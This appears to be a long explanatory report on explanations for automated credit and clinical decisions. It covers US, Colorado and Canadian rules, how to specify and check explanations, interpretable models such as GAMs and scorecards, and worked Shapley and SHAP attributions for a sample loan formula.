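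The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2025), which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop requesting or reviewing banks' analyses of disparate impact, although they still look for deliberate differences in treatment. Disparate impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and under some state laws. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the CFPB's rule.

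### How US banks check their models

An applicant can receive accurate reasons for a decision by a bad model. If a lender's model subtracts 3 points for each percentage point of debt share when the evidence supports only 2, the notice will correctly name debt share as a reason, and the applicant will have no reason to suspect an error. Validation is meant to find such errors. People independent enough to challenge the developers test whether the model performs as expected.

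From 2011, US banks followed guidance on model risk management known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, published as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance mentions "interpretability measures" once, as a check that may be more practical than studying a model's theoretical construction. It gives comparison with other models as an alternative, so a bank could follow the guidance on that point without measuring which inputs drive its model.

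The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it. Our loan formula would probably fall outside that definition if someone had chosen its numbers by hand, but Regulation B would still require the lender to give reasons for every refusal.

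SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions towards a goal, but covers other AI models. The agencies called both excluded types "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The OCC promised in the bulletin that a request for information about banks' use of AI would follow.

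The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that the old framework suited conventional statistical models better than language models, but criticises the agencies for removing it without a replacement for newer AI. It expects examiners to keep asking banks about these systems. A bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications must still give applicants the principal reasons for each refusal, but SR 26-2 does not explain how to check whether those reasons are true.

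The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026, when it announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for all AI. The framework covers agentic systems and applies to ordinary banking activities, including credit decisions. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the factors a bank could consider when it classifies the risk of a use include explainability, the consequences of the decision and whether they can be reversed. The OCC acknowledges in the framework that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach of the law, and that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations.

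The OCC's supervisory framework creates no new obligations either. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

Better Markets, a US non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, considers the OCC's AI guidance for banks inadequate. The group objects that the guidance does not address the risk of a model rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and that it leaves banks to work out what AI means for fair lending (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). In a separate report, it called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models.

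Regulation B already guarantees applicants reasons, so the proposal for audits would add more. An applicant who receives four reasons has no practical way to test them, and if examiners don't test them either, errors may go unnoticed outside the bank. Better Markets also argues that the framework neglects the responsibility of boards and is inconsistent on whether AI is a separate category of risk. The first complaint seems too strong, because a passage in Morrison Foerster's summary covers how boards and senior managers may assign responsibility for AI, though it doesn't require them to. The second has some basis, because examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk category or require a separate risk appetite for it, yet the same passage suggests that a board may set one.

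### Colorado's AI law

Outside credit, Americans often have no right to know the reasons for a decision. A 2024 Colorado law would have required companies to state the principal reasons for adverse decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and lending when AI played a substantial part. The state amended the law before it took effect, and the new version applies from 1 January 2027.

In *Colorado just blinked on AI and we're going to pay for it*, an opinion piece in the Denver newspaper *Westword*, Samayoa (2026) objects that the amended law requires only a plain-language description of AI's role, not an explanation of its reasoning. In the loan example, a lender could describe the software's role completely by writing "Our software calculated a score, and we refused your application because the score was too low", without mentioning income, debt or credit history. A borrower would still get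 the principal reasons under Regulation B, but a rejected job applicant could not rely on that regulation.

Even in lending, the Colorado law may cover decisions that Regulation B doesn't. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has adopted rules that expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection. Regulation B doesn't require a notice when a lender acts because an existing account is in default, so if software denies a payment plan to a borrower in default, the borrower might get information only under the state law. The Colorado rules also specify when a company can decline a request for human review.

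### Canada's rules

In Canada, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) applies its Guideline E-23 on model risk to federally regulated banks and insurers of every size from 1 May 2027. The guideline's definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning, and institutions are to check riskier models in more depth. OSFI expects the institutions it supervises to follow its guidelines, whereas the US agencies have promised not to criticise banks for departing from SR 26-2.

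E-23 concerns the soundness of the institution, so it doesn't require a bank to explain a refusal to the borrower. A bank could have excellent validation reports and still send a refusal letter that gives no reasons.

Other Canadian rules do give information to individuals, depending on who makes the decision and where. Federal departments must explain the principal factors behind their automated decisions. Under Quebec's private-sector privacy law, a business that makes a decision exclusively by automated means must, on request, tell the person which personal information it used and the reasons and "principal factors and parameters" behind the decision. "Parameters" here presumably means inputs, not model weights. The person can also have the information corrected and give their view to someone at the business who can review the decision.

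### Clinical software that a doctor can check

US law uses explainability as one test of which medical software needs regulation. Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients normally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Since 2016 the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has exempted some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. To qualify, the software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it when making decisions about a patient. Software that analyses medical images or signals does not qualify, even if its recommendations are well explained.

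Software that fails the test can still be sold, but the FDA regulates it as a device. A developer can either let the clinician check each recommendation or, if the device needs FDA review, show the agency that it is safe and effective.

A clinician checking a program's recommendation needs different information than a loan applicant gets from a notice under Regulation B. Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of a drug and lists "age, kidney function, weight" as its reasons. The clinician can confirm the three values but cannot tell whether the recommendation follows from them. If the program adds the kidney test result, the threshold it applied and the dosing guideline behind that threshold, the clinician can work out the dose independently and may notice that the guideline doesn't apply to this patient. A ranking of inputs from a post-hoc method would add little to the first list, because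 it would show which values most influenced the model's output without giving any medical grounds for the dose.

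## Writing the specification and choosing a model that can meet it

Laws require lenders to give "meaningful information" or "specific reasons", but these phrases are too vague to test software against. A specification turns them into testable requirements. For each explanation, it states who will ask for it, what question it must answer, what the lender must record when making the decision, how exact the answer must be, and how to check it. The lender should write the specification before choosing a model, because some models can't meet every requirement.

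### What the requirements should cover

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a starting point. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose these principles for systems that have to be explainable:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience understands the explanation.
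- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The explanation principle is weak by itself, because a false or unintelligible reason would satisfy it. An explanation can also be accurate when the decision is wrong. If our applicant's file contains somebody else's debts, a letter can accurately describe the calculation that led to a mistaken refusal. Phillips and colleagues use bird-identification software to illustrate two ways of exceeding a knowledge limit. Someone may give the software a photo of an apple, which it wasn't built to classify, or a photo too blurry for it to identify the bird.

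In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*. It defines explainability in relation to "a given human audience", so a system can be explainable to its engineers but not to its applicants. The final draft also distinguishes a *rationale*, which identifies what affected the decision, from a *justification*, which gives grounds that would be sufficient for the decision, whether or not they played any part in it. This distinction matters even more for legal duties, because an explanation can express either one. A lender that promises only "explanations in line with ISO/IEC" could therefore send justifications, which would not meet the EU requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied".

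Sheh and Monteath argue that compliance work needs explanations that come from the decision process itself, not post-hoc ones, and warn that users may not be able to tell which kind they have been given. The specification should therefore state where the explanation must come from.

The specification may also need a time limit. The fraud detector that Mestre and colleagues describe has 200 milliseconds to score a payment and explain the result. They recommend calculating attributions for every payment, which they expect to take under 50 milliseconds. Counterfactuals take about 100 milliseconds, so Mestre and colleagues reserve them for blocked payments that a cardholder disputes or an analyst reviews. To produce a counterfactual weeks later, the bank must have kept the inputs and the model version it used.

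### A specification for the loan model

Suppose our lender lets software decide most applications and refers the rest to a loan officer. Its specification could look like this, with tolerances chosen for illustration:

| Who asks | Question | What the lender records | How exact the answer must be | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why did you refuse me? | The inputs, the facts behind them, the points for each term and the baseline | The points and the baseline add up to the score | An auditor recalculates a sample of letters |
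| Applicant | What would have led to approval? | The pass mark and the model version | The stated change gives a score of at least 600 | The lender runs the changed case through the stored model |
| Loan officer | Can I rely on this score? | Any input outside the range of past cases | The system flags every such case | Testers submit cases outside the ranges |
| Validator | How will the model treat other cases? | Every score, and whether the borrower repaid | Scores predicted from the explanation are within 5 points of the real ones | The validator predicts the scores of 500 new cases |
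| Authority or court | What happened in this case? | All of the above, with times and any reasons the officer gave | The same inputs give the same score and outcome | An outside auditor reruns the decision |

The approval check catches errors as small as rounding. Our applicant would have passed with a debt share of 13.3%. Rounding this down to 13% in the letter would be safe, because the applicant would score 601, but if it were rounded up to 14%, the applicant could follow the advice and still fail with a score of 598.

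Making the points add up is easier than describing the model well. A letter could start from the population average of 637 and subtract 60 for income, 45 for debt share and 67 for history. The total would be correct, but the reader couldn't tell that one more year of history would add 50 points and the year after that only 10. The validator's check would reveal this problem because it measures what the ISO/IEC draft calls *behavioural accuracy*, which is how closely the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions.

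To account for knowledge limits, the lender could refer applicants with incomes above €70,000 to the loan officer, since the population we assumed includes no one with an income that high. It could also refer applicants who score within 10 points of 600, where a small error in the data would change the result. The table has no check on whether applicants understand the letter, because the lender can find out only by testing the letter on people.

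### Scorecards and additive models

The first technical choice is between an interpretable model and a complex one with post-hoc explanations. With an interpretable model, the points reported in the letter are the same ones used in the calculation, so the two can't differ.

The simplest common form is the *scorecard*, which awards points for facts about a case and adds them up. Rudin traces scorecards back to at least 1928 and notes that doctors have developed hundreds. An algorithm called RiskSLIM used data to build one that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It has five terms. Four add a point each, such as being 18 to 24 at release, and the fifth, being 40 or over, subtracts a point. The predicted risk is 26.9% for a total of 0 and 88.1% for a total of 3. RiskSLIM chooses whole-number points between −10 and 10 to minimize the error plus a penalty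 for each term used, so a larger penalty produces a shorter scorecard.

A *generalised additive model* (GAM) replaces fixed points with a curve for each input:

output = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here b is a constant, x₁ to xₖ are the inputs, and each f is a curve fitted to past cases. When the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome such as default, the output is usually the logarithm of the odds, which a fixed formula converts into a probability. Many modern versions add a few terms that each depend on two inputs. An analyst can draw each one-input term as a curve, with the input on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical axis, and each two-input term as a heat map.

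The loan model fits this form. If we shift every term so that it averages zero over the population, b becomes 637:

| Term | Shape | Applicant's points |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same for everyone | 637 |
| Income | A straight line from −100 at €20,000 to +100 at €70,000 | −60 |
| Debt share | A straight line from +60 at 10% to −60 at 50% | −45 |
| History | A straight line from −50 at 0 years to +50 at 10 years | −30 |
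| Debt share and history together | −37 in one corner of the heat map, +3 elsewhere | −37 |
| Total | | 465 |

Without the joint term, the lender would have only one-input curves, and the best fit would spread the 40-point deduction to people who shouldn't receive it. Everyone with a debt share above 40 would lose 12 points, and everyone with a history under three years would lose 10. Our applicant would score 486 instead of 465. The simplified model would approve someone with an income of €60,000 and the same debt share and history, while the original would refuse them.

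An *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) is a GAM that learns its curves with boosting. Training starts with flat curves. It then takes one input at a time, fits a small decision tree to the remaining errors, and adds a fraction of that tree's output to the input's curve. After many rounds, each input's trees add up to one stepped curve. The method can then add terms for the most useful pairs of inputs. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that an EBM's explanations of individual predictions are exact, because each prediction is the sum of its terms. Other GAMs learn their curves differently, such as the neural additive models that *FlagGAM* (2026) describes, in which a neural network represents each curve.

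The best type of interpretable model depends on the data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs performed best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes, they led only slightly, and most of the other methods performed similarly. Dataset characteristics did not reliably predict which method would perform best, so a lender has to try several.

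### Monotonic constraints

A fitted curve can bend because of chance patterns in the data. If the past cases include few borrowers with incomes around €50,000 and several of them defaulted, the income curve may dip there. An applicant could then lose points after a pay rise, and a truthful explanation would have to include that fact.

A *monotonic constraint* prevents this by requiring the output never to fall, or never to rise, as a particular input increases. Training rejects any step that would break the rule. The loan formula already satisfies the obvious constraints, because more income and a longer history never lower the score, and a higher debt share never raises it.

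If the true relationship reverses somewhere, a constrained model will be less accurate there. The constraint can also remove a dip that might have revealed an error in the data. Constraining a model doesn't make it readable either. Developers can constrain an ensemble of hundreds of trees, and Rudin places models with only this sort of restriction at the opposite end of a spectrum from fully transparent ones.

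### Rudin's argument and the replies

In arguing against explaining black boxes, Rudin first calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful inputs. In her work on electrical failures in New York City, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped her team find and correct errors in the data, which improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box for predicting credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as black boxes, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

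She also has a general reason to expect this. Finite data usually allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, a group she calls a *Rashomon set*. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. This argument makes such a model plausible but doesn't guarantee one for a particular lender's data.

Rudin's second objection is that explanations can be unfaithful to the model they explain. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, she argues, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten. Even close agreement can mislead, because a model can reproduce another's outputs while using different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts, with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin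 replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

This argument is strongest against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. A single counterfactual can be exactly true of any black box, and the lender can check it by running the model again. Rudin instead objects that counterfactuals don't help a judge or loan officer who needs to combine the score with facts the model never received.

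*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns explanations into predictors and measures how much accuracy is lost compared with the black box. The loss was small on its datasets, and the paper concludes that a black box with explanations keeps its accuracy and gives up little of what an interpretable model would have shown. The small average loss is reassuring, but it doesn't help an applicant whose own explanation is wrong, so the specification still needs checks on individual letters.

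Rudin makes two policy proposals. The stronger would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A lender could apply the weaker proposal to its own purchases, so that it could compare a black box's accuracy with that of interpretable models. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that vendors may lose income if anyone can copy their model.

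### How large the accuracy gap is

Most studies of credit models measure accuracy with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as a greater risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Studies from 2026 found gaps of very different sizes. Alcarva's *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) used a health survey. The table also includes the comparison in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*.

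| Data | Interpretable model | AUC | Complex model | AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | Logistic regression | 0.734 | Neural network | 0.792 | 0.058 |
| Datasets used to test explanations | GAM with smooth curves | 0.900 | Black box | 0.917 | 0.017 |
| Health survey | EBM | 0.843 | TabICL | 0.844 | 0.001 |

The loan gap is substantial. The neural network ranked about 79 of every 100 pairs correctly, compared with 73 for logistic regression. But logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, is one of the simplest options. Without extra terms it can't represent curved effects or interactions between inputs, so an EBM might have closed part of the gap.

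The neural network also produced less equal outcomes than logistic regression. Alcarva reports a disparate-impact ratio, which compares the rate of favourable outcomes for a disadvantaged group with the rate for everyone else, with 1 meaning equal rates. The ratio was 0.67 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the neural network. Measuring the disparity made it possible to design training that reduced it, raising the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765. The resulting model was more accurate than logistic regression and produced more equal outcomes.

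Larger benchmarks make single datasets less decisive. *TabArena* (2025) compares methods on 51 datasets and rates them with Elo, a system also used in chess, in which a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%. It also calculates how far the best method's error on each dataset falls below a given method's. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, published a later version of the leaderboard. Its results for three tuned models and their own are:

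| Model | Elo | How much lower the best method's error is, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 949 | 34.6% |
| EBM | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,336 | 18.1% |
| TabAbax | 1,676 | 11.1% |

The EBM is much closer to boosted trees than to the linear model. Its rating implies that it would beat XGBoost about a third of the time and TabAbax about 7% of the time. TabAbax is a *tabular foundation model*, trained in advance on artificial tables. To make predictions for a new table, it takes past cases as input along with the new case and needs no further training. A lender that used such a model would have to store those past cases as well, because the model's output depends on them.

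Foundation models have weakened Rudin's accuracy claim. The best method's error on TabArena was on average 15% lower than a tuned EBM's in the June 2025 results, and 21% lower in the later version. The gap on a particular dataset can still differ from the average. On the health survey, TabICL, also a foundation model, gained almost nothing over the EBM and took 19 minutes to score people whom the EBM scored in a tenth of a second.

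*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, moving through GAMs to complex ones, and measuring the difference in performance. The lender should decide beforehand what difference would matter; the health study used 0.005. A gap of 0.001 is hard to defend as a reason to give up exact explanations, but a gap of 0.058 might be a good one, because ranking applicants less accurately can mean refusing more people who would have repaid, and an accurate letter does little for them. If the lender chooses the complex model, its explanations must still pass the checks in the specification.

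### When a simple form is hard to read

A model can have a readable form and still be too large to read. With the fraud detector's 87 inputs, a GAM would have 87 curves and 3,741 possible pairs of inputs. Each chart might be clear, but nobody could work through them all mentally, so the model would lack what the ISO/IEC draft calls *simulatability*. Cutting terms would make the model smaller, but *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that GAMs using few inputs often made larger errors on minority classes.

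Correlated inputs cause a less visible problem, because they can change the order of the reasons in the letter without changing the score. Suppose our lender adds monthly income to the model alongside annual income. Training could put all the weight on annual income or split it between the two, and every applicant would get the same score either way. Compared with the middle of the population, our applicant loses 60 points for income and 45 for debt share. If the model splits the income points evenly, the letter lists debt share first, followed by two income losses of 30 each.

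Real inputs overlap less neatly, but the effect is similar. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* shows three GAMs of similar accuracy, trained on the same data about reoffending, whose curves show very different patterns. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes the same effect in forecasts of demand for shared bicycles. Each set of curves represents its own model exactly, but none can establish how income or age affects people in the world. Rudin is hopeful of finding a readable model because many different models can be similarly accurate, but that variety also makes the choice of any one model's curves partly arbitrary.

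Engineered inputs, which developers calculate from other facts, may mean nothing to the person affected. The fraud detector uses a cardholder's spending over the past hour, day and week compared with their usual pattern. The explanation "Your 24-hour spending ratio was high" may be accurate, but the cardholder can't check it without seeing the underlying payments.

Even the loan model has an engineered input, because debt share is calculated from income. Our applicant spends €13,500 a year on debts. If that amount stays the same, a higher income also reduces the debt share, and the applicant needs an income of about €43,400. If debt share is instead held at 45%, the formula gives a required income of €63,750. A letter based only on the model's inputs would therefore overstate the required income by about €20,000, so the specification requires the lender to record the facts behind the inputs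 too.

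## Calculating how much each input contributed to one decision

When a model doesn't assign points to each input, a lender has to calculate the attributions by varying the inputs and recording how the output changes. We can check these methods by hand on the loan formula. It has only one interaction between inputs, but that is enough to cause most of the difficulties.

### Replacing one input at a time

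The simplest method replaces one of the applicant's inputs with a reference value and leaves the others unchanged. Here the reference values are those of the person in the middle of the population (income 45, debt share 30, history 5), who scores 640.

- An income of 45 would raise the applicant's score from 465 to 525, a gain of 60.
- A debt share of 30 would raise it to 550, a gain of 85.
- A history of 5 years would raise it to 535, a gain of 70.

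The gains add up to 215, but the gap between the two people is 175. The method counts the 40-point joint deduction twice, because either a lower debt share or a longer history would remove it.

If we work in the opposite direction and give the middle person the applicant's values one at a time, we miss the deduction, because neither a debt share of 45 nor a history of 2 years triggers it alone. The score falls by 60, 45 and 30, a total of 135.

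In a model without interactions, both directions give the same answer and the parts add up. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), who worked on model risk at the US bank Wells Fargo, wanted a method for refusal notices. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, they point out that dividing the gap among the inputs becomes non-trivial as soon as even a linear model has an interaction. Although the results of single replacements can't serve as shares of the gap when inputs interact, they are still true of the model, and an applicant who asks what a lower debt share would do should be told 85.

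### Averaging over every order

We can get contributions that add up by changing the middle person's inputs to the applicant's one at a time. The contributions then always total −175, but the joint deduction is assigned to whichever of debt share and history changes last. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its players, averages each input's contribution over all possible orders.

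| Order of the changes | Income | Debt share | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt share, history | −60 | −45 | −70 |
| Income, history, debt share | −60 | −85 | −30 |
| Debt share, income, history | −60 | −45 | −70 |
| Debt share, history, income | −60 | −45 | −70 |
| History, income, debt share | −60 | −85 | −30 |
| History, debt share, income | −60 | −85 | −30 |
| Average | −60 | −65 | −50 |

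The general formula for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and n is the total number of inputs. The *value function* v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For debt share, the sets are the empty set (weight 1/3, change −45), income alone (1/6, −45), history alone (1/6, −85) and both (1/3, −85). The weighted changes again add up to −65.

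The case for this average rests on four axioms, which *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) sets out:

- **Efficiency:** the contributions add up to the whole gap.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that always make the same difference get the same value.
- **Dummy:** an input that never makes a difference gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if a model is the sum of two models, an input's value is the sum of its values in each.

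Once the value function is fixed, only the Shapley value satisfies all four. In the loan case, linearity lets us treat the joint deduction as a separate model. Symmetry then means its 40 points must be split evenly between the two inputs, because the deduction depends on both equally.

This result depends on symmetry. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived Shapley values from three similar properties and wrote that they didn't need symmetry as well. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, gave a counterexample that changes the inputs in the same order every time. For our applicant, changing income, then debt share, then history gives −60, −45 and −70. These values add up, and an unused input would get nothing, but they violate symmetry. The even split is therefore a convention about fair division,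 and nothing in the loan formula assigns 20 of the 40 points to debt share.

### Choosing the baseline

The axioms don't say whom to compare the applicant with. The table gives the Shapley values against four different people.

| Reference (income, debt share, history) | Score | Income | Debt share | History | Two largest losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the population (45, 30, 5) | 640 | −60 | −65 | −50 | Debt share, income |
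| Just above the pass mark (32, 35, 8) | 603 | −8 | −50 | −80 | History, debt share |
| Best in the population (70, 10, 10) | 850 | −160 | −125 | −100 | Income, debt share |
| Middle, but with the applicant's history (45, 30, 2) | 610 | −60 | −85 | 0 | Debt share, income |

Each of the three inputs ranks first in at least one row. If the lender gives the applicant two reasons, income is one of them in the first row but not in the second, where the reference person earns only €2,000 more than the applicant.

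The first two rows roughly match the two comparison groups in the US credit commentary, all applicants and those at or slightly above the pass mark. But one person can't represent a whole group, and the group average at the pass mark put debt share first, not history. Averaging over many reference people is safer than picking one, and it keeps the total equal to the average gap.

Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly use reference values at or near the best possible, as in the third row. They consider percentiles such as the median more reasonable, and also discuss using the nearest point at which the applicant would pass. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, so switching between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the result.

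Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving the reference the applicant's own values for anything the applicant can't change, so that the attribution covers only inputs the applicant can change. The last row does this for history. The result may help someone plan their next application, but it would be a poor basis for a US refusal notice, because it gives history a contribution of zero and could hide a principal reason for the refusal.

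An audit for discrimination needs yet another reference, because the auditor wants to know whether the system would have treated the candidate differently as a member of the advantaged group, which a comparison with the average candidate would not show. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) therefore sets the candidate's protected characteristics to those of the advantaged group.

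The effect is just as large in more realistic models. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) trained boosted trees on simulated credit files and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with two sets of 50 people who had only just passed, one chosen at random and the other chosen for having the most similar files. Switching from the random set to the similar set changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. Errors in the trained model mattered much less, since the true risk formula gave the same leading reason as the trained model in 93% of cases.

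One of their applicants had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of the available credit on cards and similar accounts. The applicant's log odds of default were 1.76 higher than the random group's. Late payments added 1.87, and other inputs offset part of that, including card use at −0.07. Compared with the similar group, card use contributed the most, 1.14, and late payments contributed only 0.61. The random group also used 53% of its credit on average, so card use couldn't explain why that group passed. Everyone in the similar group had paid late at some point, but the group used only 27% of its credit.

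Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was so large. They treat the choice of comparison group as a policy decision that the Shapley rule can't settle. A lender should set the comparison group in its specification before seeing any applicant's results, because otherwise it could choose the group that gives the most convenient reasons.

### How SHAP estimates the values

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which is both a method and software. It starts from the model's average output over a population and defines v(S) as the expected output when we know only the inputs in S. In practice, the user supplies a *background population*, usually a sample of past cases, and the software uses its values to fill in the inputs outside S.

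With the whole loan population as background, the starting point is 637, and the applicant's values are −60 for income, −64.5 for debt share and −47.5 for history. The joint deduction no longer splits evenly between debt share (19.5 points) and history (17.5 points), because fewer people have a high debt share (25%) than a short history (30%). A lender that wants to compare the applicant with people near the pass mark can limit the background to those people.

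The exact calculation soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Three inputs give 8 combinations of applicant and reference values, and 20 inputs give about a million, which Nair and colleagues consider manageable. The fraud detector's 87 inputs would give about 10²⁶.

SHAP can therefore work from samples. Suppose it draws a background person with an income of 60, a debt share of 20 and a history of 1 year, who scores 690. It also draws a random order for changing the inputs: debt share, income, history. Changing debt share to 45 lowers the score by 115 points, including the whole joint deduction. Changing income to 30 lowers it by another 120, and changing history to 2 raises it by 10, which gives 465. The software repeats this many times and averages the changes for each input.

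Sampling error can change the reasons given for a decision when two inputs have close values. For our applicant, debt share is only 4.5 points ahead of income. With 100 draws of this kind, income would rank above debt share about a quarter of the time, and with 1,000 draws about 3% of the time. The lender should keep increasing the number of draws until the ranking stops changing.

TreeSHAP is a much faster method for tree ensembles. A tree uses yes-or-no questions to sort cases into final groups called leaves, and each leaf holds a number that goes into the score. When a question concerns a missing input, the method can follow both branches and weight them by the share of training cases that took each one. Suppose one tree contains the joint deduction. With only the applicant's history fixed, 25% of cases go down the branch for a high debt share, so the expected deduction is 10 points. The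 calculation needs no random draws. There are also shortcuts for neural networks, some of which use gradients.

Approximate Shapley values can be wrong. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the SHAP tool's results with exact Shapley values on models small enough to calculate them. The two almost never ranked the inputs in the same order. The exact values assume that every combination of inputs is equally likely, so some of the mismatch could come from SHAP using different background data. Still, the mismatch is a good reason to test the software on a model with a known answer.

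### When inputs are correlated

The inputs in the loan population are independent, but real inputs rarely are. When inputs depend on each other, we have to choose how to fill in the missing ones. The *interventional* version draws them from the background, ignoring the fixed inputs. The *conditional* version draws them only from people who share the fixed values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent.

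Suppose the lender's files also record the age of the applicant's oldest account, which always equals the length of their credit history. The formula doesn't use the account's age.

| Version | Income | Debt share | History | Account age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −60 | −64.5 | −47.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | −60 | −68 | −22 | −22 |

The conditional version gives 22 points to an input that the formula ignores, because knowing the account age gives the same information as knowing the history. It also changes the value for debt share, even though the model is unchanged. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) prove the general result in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They warn that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different figures only because one of them counted a duplicate as a separate input.

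Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten inputs. The conditional version gave non-zero values to the other seven. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such values that a model uses a forbidden input.

Some researchers want attributions to include indirect influence. If a model uses postcodes that closely track ethnicity, but not ethnicity itself, the interventional version assigns ethnicity zero influence, while the conditional version can reveal the connection. The better version depends on the task. The US and EU duties to explain concern what the model used, so the interventional version seems to fit them better. A validator looking for proxies may also want the conditional version.

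The interventional version has its own serious weakness because it scores people who can't exist. If the model did use account age, the method would combine the applicant's 2-year history with somebody else's 8-year account age. The loan formula would still give a sensible result, but a trained network may return almost anything because its training data included no such case. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack in which a developer exploits this by building a model that discriminates against real people but not in the artificial cases that the explanation method creates, so the explanation makes the model look fair.

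The conditional version avoids impossible people but requires estimating how the inputs depend on one another. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes this estimate with models trained in advance on many tables. Looking up matching people in the data instead can fail badly. If no past applicant had exactly the same income, debt share or history, fixing any one input leaves only the applicant, and each input gets a third of the gap, about −57. Sundararajan and Najmi show that accepting near matches helps, but they find no clear rule for how near the matches should be.

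Another option is to use knowledge about causes. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops the symmetry axiom and averages only over orders that fit what the analyst knows, such as those that put causes before their effects. Kumar and colleagues object that the result then depends heavily on how much the analyst knows.

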